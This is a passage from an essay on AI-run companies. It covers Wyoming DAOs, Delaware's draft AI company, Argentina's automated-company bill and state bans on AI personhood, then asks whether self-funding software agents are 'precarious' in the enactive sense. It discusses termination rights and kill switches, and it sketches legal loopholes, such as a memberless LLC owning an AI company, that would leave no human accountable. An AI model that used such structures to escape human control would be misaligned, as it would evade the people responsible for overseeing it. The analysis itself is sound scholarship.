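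A Wyoming DAO dissolves when its fixed term ends, when a majority of members vote for it, or when an event named in its smart contracts or founding documents occurs. It also dissolves if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action, and the state can close it if it no longer has a lawful purpose. Maya's machine would meet the activity requirement by selling crisps, but a Plantoid that spent a year waiting for donations might not.

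In 2024 Wyoming added a separate form for nonprofit DAOs, which needs at least 100 members. That is a long way from zero.

### Delaware's company with an AI manager

Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, has drafted the proposal that comes closest to allowing a company run by software. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, which could own property, make contracts and go to court. For the first 30 months, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a committee approves each one and may exempt it from particular rules.

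Under the draft, the AI manages the AIC but doesn't own it. An AIC must have exactly one member, and it dissolves when it has none. Its operating agreement can't change this, so the method Maya used would fail. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC, so two AICs can't own each other.

The draft may leave a gap, because an AIC's member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC and it doesn't forbid that LLC to be memberless. Someone who accepted Bayern's argument could try to make a zero-member LLC the member of an AIC. But the application must name an individual as a contact person, and the committee could refuse it. At least during the trial, the committee's judgement would be the main safeguard against such a structure.

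The member can dissolve the company, take out profits, and change the AI's abilities or training. It must also swear that it can terminate the agent. The state can suspend a trial immediately if, for instance, it has reasonable grounds to think the company is about to break the law. No court can review the committee's final decision.

The financial rules are stricter than those for an ordinary LLC. An AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must have at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, an invented figure, and the company owes $30,000:

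$30,000 + $50,000 = $80,000

The company needs more than $80,000 in assets, including $50,000 in cash. If it has $90,000 but only $40,000 is in cash, its member must add another $10,000. Creditors can enforce this duty. An automaton that runs short of money has to find a customer or stop, whereas an AIC can demand money from its owner. It is unclear whether stablecoins would count as cash, because the draft's definition mentions money, currency and bank balances.

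The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended any consequence of its acts that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen, and that the agent and its company know any fact the agent can derive from its training. A language model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts, so an AIC that sold a recalled toaster would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the recall.

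*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the main argument for the AIC. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay founded Norm Ai, the company that leads the project with the state. They argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that, without a legal entity to give victims someone to sue, it will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

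This is reasonable, but it applies mainly to people who want to follow the rules. The anonymous operator who worries Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez has no reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* also points out that one of the two would run the programme while the other's firm is building it.

Delaware has a financial interest too. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit". This is the competition between states that LoPucki described, although Delaware also wants to supervise the companies closely.

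Nobody can form an AIC yet. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027. Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier said an AI agent probably couldn't start an ordinary LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Maya would avoid that obstacle by filing the paperwork herself.

### Argentina's automated companies

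In May 2026, the government of President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. The minister Federico Sturzenegger distinguished the bill's two relevant company forms before a Senate committee in June, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). One is the automated company, a subtype of the ordinary corporation. Algorithms or AI agents run it without employees, and its name must include the word "Automated", according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The other is a company based on the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO).

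The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill would make human shareholders optional but still require people in other roles. Even the DAO form, meant to be the more autonomous one, needs a human representative to sign for it and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The promoter, who sets the company up, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation until the company has registered properly.

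Under the DAO form, directors must be human, and the bill assumes that members have proved their identity. The company dissolves if its main program can never be run again. Maya's LLC could survive the loss of its software, at least on paper, but would then have nobody to make its decisions.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan, arguing that companies need an accountable human. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Harari thinks legal status would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

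Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named structure to deal with. Delaware's answer is much like his, but it also requires a member to put in money, which matters because registering a company does little for its victims if it can't pay them.

The bill has moved slowly. On 24 June, Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026) quoted the minister as seeing no reason why such companies would be less safe than others. On 11 August, Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) described the committee debate as newly revived. The committee was still discussing the bill on 19 August, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026), and Senator Daniel Bensusán complained that nobody would answer for the harm such companies did. There seems to be no later report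 of a vote. A separate proposal in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* ("Regime for Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility"), would also regulate automated companies and DAOs.

### Laws against AI personhood

Other legislatures have tried to rule out legal personhood for software. Idaho's H.B. 720, which became law in 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, land and bodies of water. Utah therefore could not recognise terra0's black gum tree as a person, although the state has had a law recognising DAOs since 2023.

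These laws are short, but the Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* is much more detailed. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. An appointment to such a post would be void. LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* recorded the bill in a House committee on 23 September 2025. There seems to be no report that it has passed, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session finishes at the end of 2026.

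Missouri legislators have introduced several similar bills. According to their almost identical official summaries, two House bills, *HB 1769* and *HB 1746*, deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood". Neither seems to have become law.

### Would a ban reach Maya's company?

On a narrow reading, the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah don't affect Maya's LLC. The LLC is a person because the state treats companies as persons, however its operating agreement provides for decisions to be made. Bayern's construction gives the software itself no legal status, so it doesn't conflict with a ban on AI personhood. North Dakota's wording supports this reading, because its definition of "person" excludes AI but includes organisations.

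The broad reading is based on the statute's purpose. A legislature that denied personhood to AI presumably didn't want software to get the same powers through a company that someone registered. In Utah, a lawyer could argue that a court "recognises" AI personhood in substance if it enforces a contract that a program alone decided to make, for a company in which no human has any control.

This argument is hard to limit. Ordinary companies let software set prices and trade shares every day, and nobody thinks that makes the software a person. A court could limit the argument to companies where no human can overrule the program, but the three statutes don't mention such a limit. The narrow reading therefore seems better for the laws already in force.

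Ohio's bill would be harder to avoid. Its ban covers a manager "or similar role", and a program whose decisions bind the company has a very similar role. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official summary, describes the ban as covering any "leadership position in a business entity". Maya could reply that she never appointed the software and that the company merely agreed to act on its output. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, would be unlikely to accept this. He told News From The States that courts should say "it is the human who transgressed", and not a machine that somebody hid behind.

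The property rules are easier to get around. The bill bars AI systems from owning or controlling property, and it attributes everything an AI manages to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. If that person is Maya, who built the machine, she gets back the money she tried to give up, along with the liability. But the bill's definition of a person includes companies, so Maya's LLC, which operates the software, could claim to be the person responsible, and the assets would stay where they were.

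The bill's definition of AI leaves another loophole. It covers software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving. That clearly includes a language model, but it might not include a simple program that reorders crisps when the shelf is empty. Bayern's method works even with a program that simple.

If Ohio and Delaware both passed their bills, an AI agent would be the lawful manager of an AIC under Delaware law, but its appointment would be void under Ohio law. The internal affairs doctrine supports applying Delaware law, but Ohio's ban covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", with no exception for companies formed elsewhere. If an Ohio supplier tried to collect on an unpaid invoice, the AIC's lawyers might argue that nobody had authority to order the goods.

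## Whether running out of money is precariousness

Several builders of self-funding artifacts have compared them to living things. De Filippi calls the Plantoid a blockchain-based lifeform, and Masumori and colleagues described ether as a kind of energy for their drawing contracts. An artifact that has to earn money or stop looks a little like an animal that has to eat or starve. The enactive approach is a good standard for testing this likeness because it has an unusually exact account of what an animal's need consists of.

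### What an organism needs

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in the 1960s that metabolism gives organisms a peculiar kind of identity. Unlike a stone, which lasts because its matter stays put, an organism keeps its form while its matter changes. It isn't tied to any particular atoms, but it has to keep finding new ones.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes a 1968 essay in which Jonas contrasted organisms with artifacts. For Jonas, an artifact remains the same thing because people remember it and treat it as the same, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". This kind of ownership is separate from legal property. A sheep that legally belongs to a farmer still maintains itself, regardless of what is in the farmer's records. A company without members might own everything it uses, yet it would exist only because people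 keep a register and honour an agreement.

Jonas thought that purpose enters the world here, because an organism goes on existing only if it does certain things.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo turned this thought into a definition in *Extended Life* (2009). He calls circumstances precarious if a system's separate processes would run down without the system's organisation "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation", meaning that the surroundings stay the same and only the organisation is lost. Suppose somebody grinds up yeast cells and leaves the juice in warm sugar water. The juice ferments for a while, but its enzymes break down and nothing replaces them, so the reactions gradually stop with plenty of sugar left. Intact yeast in the same sugar water would keep making new enzymes.

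*The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes a procedure for finding such systems. A scientist interferes with processes one at a time. If stopping process A also stops process B, she draws an arrow from A to B. Turning down a thermostat only changes the temperature of a room, so she draws no arrow, but unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation, so she draws one. A group of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member. Such a group can still depend on things outside it. Plants need sunlight, for instance, but the sun is outside the network because it doesn't depend on plants.

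Closure alone is too easy to find, since even the squares in a simple computer simulation can keep one another in a steady state. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness, which means that each process in the network must stop once the rest of the network is gone. A process that outside support alone could keep going isn't precarious.

The finances of a Conway Automaton fit a diagram of this kind, with arrows from income to server to program and back to income. The loop is closed only while the agent earns enough to pay for its server. By this test, sami, the OpenLife agent, wasn't precarious during the weeks when somebody else must have been paying its bills.

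### A computer that looks for its own power

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, make the best case for the analogy, although they don't discuss money. Their example is a Turing machine, a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. They argue that a physical Turing machine is already operationally closed, because what it writes affects what it reads later.

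Villalobos and Dewhurst then ask whether such a machine could also be precarious. Designers normally keep a computer's power supply independent of its calculations, so a computer that gets its sums wrong doesn't lose electricity. Villalobos and Dewhurst point out that designers choose to do this for users' convenience. One could build a mobile machine that runs on chemical fuel and whose only task is to calculate where to find more of it. Its computing and its fuel supply would then depend on each other. They conclude that this machine would have "at least some degree" of precariousness, or something close to it.

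An automaton that pays its own bills has much the same structure, with customers in place of fuel. If the argument works for the mobile machine, it presumably works for the automaton too, at least where the loop is concerned.

Villalobos and Dewhurst caution that imagining such a machine doesn't prove that a computer can be precarious in the full enactive sense, which also involves norms, purposes and individuality. The automaton has more trouble meeting those further requirements.

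### Three conditions of agency

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for a system to be an agent. It must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings (individuality). It must be the active source of some of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry). It must also regulate those interactions according to norms of its own (normativity).

Their examples show how a system can meet two conditions and fail the third. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and warmth is good for it, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten isn't the agent. Someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremors, but the tremors serve none of that person's norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A gas in a container isn't even an individual, because the container holds it together.

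The second condition has a mathematical form. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

dS/dt = F(S, E), given Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), given Q

Δp = H(S), for a limited time, where p is part of Q

The first two lines are symmetrical, since the system and the environment change each other. The third line breaks the symmetry because the system, for a while, alters some of the conditions of the exchange. A diver on a cliff uses her legs to change from standing to falling. Someone pushed off the same cliff falls in almost the same way but didn't bring about the change.

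An automaton meets this condition fairly well. When its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and slows its heartbeat, and it can look for different customers or change its prices. A Plantoid does much worse. It responds to a donation with light and movement, but it cannot change how many people walk past.

Individuality is harder to attribute to the automaton. Its program may run on a rented machine in one place and its language model on a company's computers in another, while its wallet is an entry on thousands of copies of a ledger. People call this collection one agent because Wen's software connects the parts and gives them a single name, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. If somebody copied the program, the key and the memory to a second server, nothing in either version would show which was the original.

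Normativity depends on where the standard of success comes from. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that a component that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of how the rest of the system is organised, acts as an external constraint on that system. The Automaton's tiers are a good example, because Wen's project fixed them in advance and they would be the same for an agent that sells poems and one that checks websites for broken links.

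Di Paolo uses "adaptivity" to mean the capacity to notice that things are getting worse and act before they become fatal. The tiers depend only on the balance, so they treat two automatons with 80 cents each alike, even if one lost $6 yesterday and is heading for trouble while the other gained 50 cents. The language model reads both the balance and the history every turn, so it may well work out the trend. In that respect the model is more like an adaptive organism than the tiers are, though its goal still comes from the creator's prompt.

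Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) restates the general idea that in agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. Barandiaran and colleagues wrote in 2009 that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the network could consist of habits or social practices. So they don't exclude an automaton merely because it is made of software.

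### A glider and three kinds of fragility

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) divides precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. It illustrates all three with a glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life.

The game takes place on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rules. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A glider consists of five live squares, and *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) explains that after four steps the same shape reappears slightly further along the diagonal. The glider travels because squares die behind it and come alive in front, while the squares themselves stay in place.

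Systemic fragility means that the pattern as a whole can fall apart. Take a glider with three live squares in a row, a fourth above the right-hand end of the row, and a fifth diagonally above and to the left of the fourth. Deleting the fifth square turns the other four into a motionless ring of six squares within three steps, and the glider never returns. Other disturbances do no lasting harm. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts all the possible disturbances of a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't.

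Processual fragility concerns the parts. Each live square in the glider depends on the others, because it needs two or three live neighbours to survive the next step. Thermodynamic fragility is dependence on a flow of usable energy. The standard rules don't include energy, so on this point the glider can only stand in for a physical system.

Beer and Di Paolo distinguish the kinds of fragility by asking which features of a system are hardwired and which emerge and need upkeep. The glider emerges, but the grid and its rules are hardwired and keep working after the glider disappears. Di Paolo had made a similar point in 2009 about another pattern on a grid, which sustains itself but not the rules that produce it. A cell, by contrast, has to make most of the machinery it runs on.

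An automaton shows systemic fragility because it can stop permanently. Its processual fragility is limited to a few items, such as the server rental. The language model, the chips and the payment network, like the electrical grid, would keep running without it. On thermodynamic fragility, the data centre needs electricity but would buy it for its other customers anyway.

The glider is a stronger case of precariousness than the automaton in one way, because the conditions that kill it follow from its shape and the rules, whereas an automaton counts as dead at a number set in its software. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) therefore uses the glider as a simple case of limits that are intrinsic to a system.

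### The cases side by side

The table describes plans where nobody carried them out, and includes two of terra0's trees because money affects them differently.

| Case | Who controls the funds | Who holds title | Where the income comes from | What happens at zero | Does a refill restart it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantoid | The contract, if it holds ether; for the first one's bitcoin, whoever had the key | The artist or a buyer owns the metal | Donations and sales of NFTs | It cannot commission a successor but stays on display | It never stopped |
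| terra0's forest (2016 plan) | A smart contract that relies on the founders' software | The founders, since a contract cannot hold land | Logging licences | Monitoring and sales stop, and the trees keep growing | The software restarts, but the forest has changed |
| terra0's bonsai | Unclear | Not the tree | Visitors' donations | Payments for care stop, and the tree may dry out | Not if the tree has died |
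| terra0's black gum in Pittsburgh | The museum that pays for its care | The college, at the last report | The museum | It grows with less care | It never stopped |
| Ethereum drawing contract | Its code | Unsettled | Sales of drawings, for test ether | It stops making copies | Yes |
| Spore.fun agent | A program in an enclave, though developers have a kill switch | Unsettled | Buyers of its token | Nobody pays for the enclave, so it stops | Only if its key and memory survive |
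| Truth Terminal | Ayrey and a council | Apparently Ayrey | Gifts of meme coins | It continues at Ayrey's expense | It never stopped |
| Conway Automaton | The agent and usually its creator | Presumably its creator | Whatever it can sell | It stops | Yes, if its files survive |
| Zero-member LLC (untested) | The software named in its agreement | The company | Its business | Creditors can claim its assets, and the state may dissolve it | Only if it still exists |

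Controlling money is quite separate from needing it. A drawing contract has better control of its funds than anything else in the table, but if its balance is empty, it loses only the chance to reproduce. Truth Terminal has had by far the largest fortune, and it could lose all of it and stay online.

terra0's trees differ from everything else in the table because they are alive whatever their accounts say. The black gum makes its own wood and leaves from air, water and minerals, and it would do so if the museum, the college and the lobby group all went bankrupt. It is precarious because it is a tree. The bonsai is as well, and there an empty wallet could have led to a real death, because it lived indoors and its hosts had promised to water it only when it paid them. But the money didn't make the bonsai precarious. It only made an existing need depend on donations.

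### Pausing and decaying

When an animal cell runs out of energy, the pumps in its membrane fail, salt and water leak in, and the cell swells and may burst. Supplying sugar after that doesn't save it. A drawing contract that runs out of money only pauses, and it will be unchanged ten years later if the blockchain still exists.

An automaton falls somewhere in between. If it runs on its creator's computer, its files stay on the disk, and the creator can add money and restart it with the same memory. On a rented server, it may lose its memory and its key, but this happens because the host wipes the disk, not because the program has been deteriorating. A backup costing a few cents would prevent the loss.

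For the agent that Suzuki built on a test network of the Solana blockchain, running out of money is more clearly just a pause. The agent is a small neural network that spends part of its balance on each step. The blockchain rejects the next step unless the agent's key is valid, its recorded history is advancing and its balance is above zero. Suzuki calls this an "aliveness" rule but says it is his own engineering definition. The agent's program computes its neural weights from its private key, and they never change. After a year without money, the agent would have the same weights as before, so in Jonas's terms it would have lasted the way a stone does.

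### Making parts and buying them

Di Paolo's definition is mostly about production. It is based on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's term for how living systems are organised. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) divides autopoiesis into two parts. The network of processes keeps regenerating itself, and by doing so it distinguishes itself from its surroundings.

Self-funding artifacts regenerate very little. A Plantoid doesn't grow or mend its metal. When a drawing contract copies its genome, it makes a second contract and doesn't renew the first. A Spore.fun agent rents an enclave that Phala's customers would use with or without the agent. An automaton spends most of its budget on inference from models that Anthropic, OpenAI and others trained at enormous expense, and spending more doesn't make it any better able to train one.

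The best argument that an automaton produces itself is that it can rewrite its own code. Software needs repair even though it doesn't wear out, because the services around it keep changing. A program that nobody updates eventually fails, as De Filippi has found with the software that links her sculptures to the blockchain. If an automaton detects that a payment service has changed its format and patches its own code, it has done some maintenance, without which it would stop earning.

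But the automaton repairs only a small part of itself. It patches a few files, while people maintain its operating system, its model, the server's hardware and the building around it. A cell, by contrast, also repairs the parts that do its repairs. An enzyme that copies DNA, for example, is itself made from instructions in the DNA.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, acknowledge that engineers have found it hard to design machines that physically produce themselves. A robot that could mine, refine and assemble its own replacement parts might never need money, yet it would come much closer to meeting the enactive definition than a well-funded agent would.

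### Deleting a line of code

Some artifacts stop when they run out of money only because their designers programmed them to. One can test for this by imagining the instruction deleted and asking whether the artifact would still stop.

Without Spore.fun's rule about tokens that missed their target, an agent that could afford its enclave would have continued. Suzuki likewise added two rules for his agent, a charge for each step and the requirement of a positive balance. Without them, his agent could continue on an empty account, though it would still need a host computer and somebody to pay the network's ordinary fees. His agent also doesn't yet earn anything to replace what it spends, so it lacks the loop that makes the automaton interesting.

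The Automaton gives a mixed result. Suppose its creator deletes the instruction to stop when the balance reaches zero. On Conway Cloud this makes no difference, because the host can refuse to supply a machine or a language model to a customer who hasn't paid. Now suppose that the program runs on the creator's own computer with a free, downloadable model. If the computer uses 100 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour:

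0.1 kW × 24 hours × $0.15 = $0.36 a day

The program would keep running, and the 36 cents would appear on the creator's household bill. So whether the code's bill is real or pretend depends on where it runs.

Conway Research's remark that death at a zero balance is "physics" is therefore partly true on Conway Cloud, but false when the agent runs on its creator's own computer. Gas is another real cost, and deleting a line from a drawing contract wouldn't remove it.

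A bill that a supplier will enforce makes an agent vulnerable in a way that an internal rule doesn't, but the agent's need for money differs from an organism's need for energy. The supplier can waive the bill, or someone else can pay it. If the price of inference halves, the automaton needs half as much money to run, although nothing about it has changed. Nobody can waive a bacterium's need for energy, because that need comes from how the bacterium works rather than from an agreement.

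The difference also bears on Di Paolo and Thompson's stronger claim that a program can partly model precariousness, for example by making some quantity decay over time, but can never fully capture it. Real precariousness is the tendency of the material itself to break down, which a formula for decay doesn't have. Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, similarly argues that orthodox computational theories of mind have missed how mortality helps make things matter to an organism.

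This claim leaves room for machines whose materials really do fail, although it can sound like a way of ruling out machines in advance, since any decay an engineer programs will be the wrong sort. Di Paolo and Thompson write that a full model of autonomy may need a physical system with the right organisation, and that a computer doesn't typically work this way. A robot that had to keep replacing its worn joints could qualify. They don't accept a falling number as precariousness when the computer storing it is in no danger, as with Suzuki's balance and the tiers on the creator's desk.

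### Spores and dried tardigrades

Some living things pause too. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, loses nearly all its water when the moss around it dries out. It then shows no detectable metabolism, but a drop of water can revive it years later. Bacterial spores can stay dormant much longer. If these are living things, a defender of the automaton can say that pausing when its balance reaches zero and restarting after a refill doesn't disqualify it.

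This reply is right about the first test. Pausing doesn't by itself show that a system lacks precariousness, since it would be odd to say that a tardigrade stops being an organism whenever it goes dormant.

The dried tardigrade doesn't support the analogy, though, because it was producing itself before the pause and resumes afterward. It prepares for drying by changing its own body, and many species make protective molecules. While dry, it slowly accumulates damage, including breaks in its DNA, and the longer it waits, the less likely it is to revive. Once wet, it repairs the damage and goes back to replacing its own parts. An empty smart contract, which other people's computers preserve the whole time, wasn't producing itself before its balance ran out and doesn't start when the money returns.

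The automaton is a closer match, since it can at least prepare for a shortage by cutting its costs. It might even pay for a backup before its money ran out, which would be much like forming a spore. But the program in the backup would still rely on others for almost everything it ran on.

### Animals that live on others' work

No animal makes everything it needs. Humans cannot make nine of the amino acids in their proteins and must get them from food. A hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail made. So it may seem unfair to object that an automaton buys its inference. Di Paolo and Thompson agree that a closed network can depend on things outside it, as plants depend on the sun.

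An animal uses its supplies to build itself. A person who eats beans breaks down the proteins and builds human proteins from the pieces. A hermit crab doesn't make its shell, but it does make its own body. An automaton, by contrast, would have only some notes, a few changes to the code, and perhaps a website left without the parts that somebody else made and maintains. These may be valuable, and a long-running agent could accumulate a lot of them, but they aren't enough to run a program.

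Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue in *Position* that needing a supply can't be what makes something a subject, because every physical system, including AI, needs energy and has to get rid of waste. They reserve that status for living bodies that maintain themselves, and conclude that it is permissible to unplug an AI that begs to stay on. They are right about energy, and this counts against the idea that an automaton has interests merely because it has bills. Their conclusion about unplugging depends on much more, including the view that conscious experience is the basic stuff of reality, which most people who accept the point about energy would not accept.

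A defender could also argue that the autonomous system is the automaton together with its host, customers and creator, much as De Filippi counts artists and donors as part of how a Plantoid reproduces. The enactive definition does allow social networks to qualify, but only if each member depends on the others, and here the dependence is mostly one-way. A host would rent its machine to someone else if an automaton disappeared, and the artists would make other sculptures if every Plantoid did. terra0's Autonomous Forest has a better claim because its association exists only to look after the forest and would lose its purpose without it, although the birches would still get on without the association.

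### Precariousness by degrees

Another reply is that precariousness comes in degrees, so an automaton might have a little of it. Some researchers in the enactive tradition have loosened the definition this way. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) points out that hurricanes and sand dunes form themselves into distinct individuals and can cease to exist, and proposes treating life as an extreme case of something common. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) says that simple structures which persist only through a flow of energy or matter share many properties with organisms.

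Di Paolo notes that bare autopoiesis doesn't come in degrees, since a system either produces itself or has disintegrated. But risk and the ability to deal with it do come in degrees, so it is reasonable to consider an automaton with real bills to pay and no sponsor more precarious than a Plantoid, which has more to lose from a power cut than from running out of money.

Even if an automaton has some small degree of precariousness, it doesn't follow that it has needs or interests, as the example of a hurricane shows. Warm, moist air rises, which lowers the pressure at the surface and draws in more warm air. The storm produces the conditions for its own continuation, and it falls apart over land without anyone switching it off. On the tests of decay, production and deleted code, a hurricane does better than any of the artifacts in the table except the trees. Yet nobody thinks warm water is good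 for a hurricane in the sense that would make us want to provide it. An automaton is far better than a hurricane at adjusting its behaviour to avoid trouble, but that comes from the language model, which has the same abilities when somebody else pays for it.

The degree of precariousness could rise. An agent that ran on its own hardware, chose and replaced the components, trained its own models and had no sponsor would have many more of the arrows running through it. Parts of this are no longer far-fetched, since models can now do long software tasks without help. Money would be useful to such an agent, but the agent's precariousness would come from having to renew its hardware and models, and would be just as great if it got them by barter.

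### Autonomy without self-maintenance

All of this assumes that autonomy has something to do with keeping oneself going, which not everyone accepts. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. Some critics of the enactive approach conclude from cases like this that self-maintenance can't be the source of all an animal's norms, since the animal's own activity can work against its survival. A defender can reply that the octopus had to maintain herself for years before she could do this. That is true, but it makes self-maintenance a precondition of her behaviour without explaining what the behaviour is for.

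If the critics are right, an automaton can be autonomous without trying to avoid bankruptcy. One that spent its last dollar finishing a job for a customer might show more autonomy than one that dropped the job to save money. The rule that it should accept death before harming anyone would also be compatible with autonomy, although the rule came from Wen's project rather than the agent.

Kiverstein and colleagues describe another possibility, which Di Paolo had proposed earlier. A pattern of behaviour can sustain itself, as a habit does, because each performance makes the next more likely. A robot that acquired such habits might have norms of its own without having a metabolism. The Spore.fun agent that learned an insult from trolls and kept using it is perhaps a crude example, since each use could put the word back into its memory. Unlike a habit, though, the stored record wouldn't fade with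 disuse. The agent's bank balance played no part in this, so anyone looking for autonomy in habits could ignore these agents' finances but would need to study their behaviour over months.

A more radical objection is that organisms don't have purposes of this kind either. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living systems*, ask whether biologists should use the language of purpose and value for living things when they have given it up for the rest of nature. They compare the enactive approach with the older theory of Humberto Maturana, who made no sharp division between organisms and machines. Villalobos and Dewhurst report that Maturana thought the structure of any physical system determines how it responds to what happens to it, and that his examples included tape recorders. On this view, sugar is good for a bacterium, and income for an automaton, only in the eyes of an observer. The two would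 then be alike, but only because neither has anything at stake, which is hardly what people mean when they call a program with a wallet a form of life.
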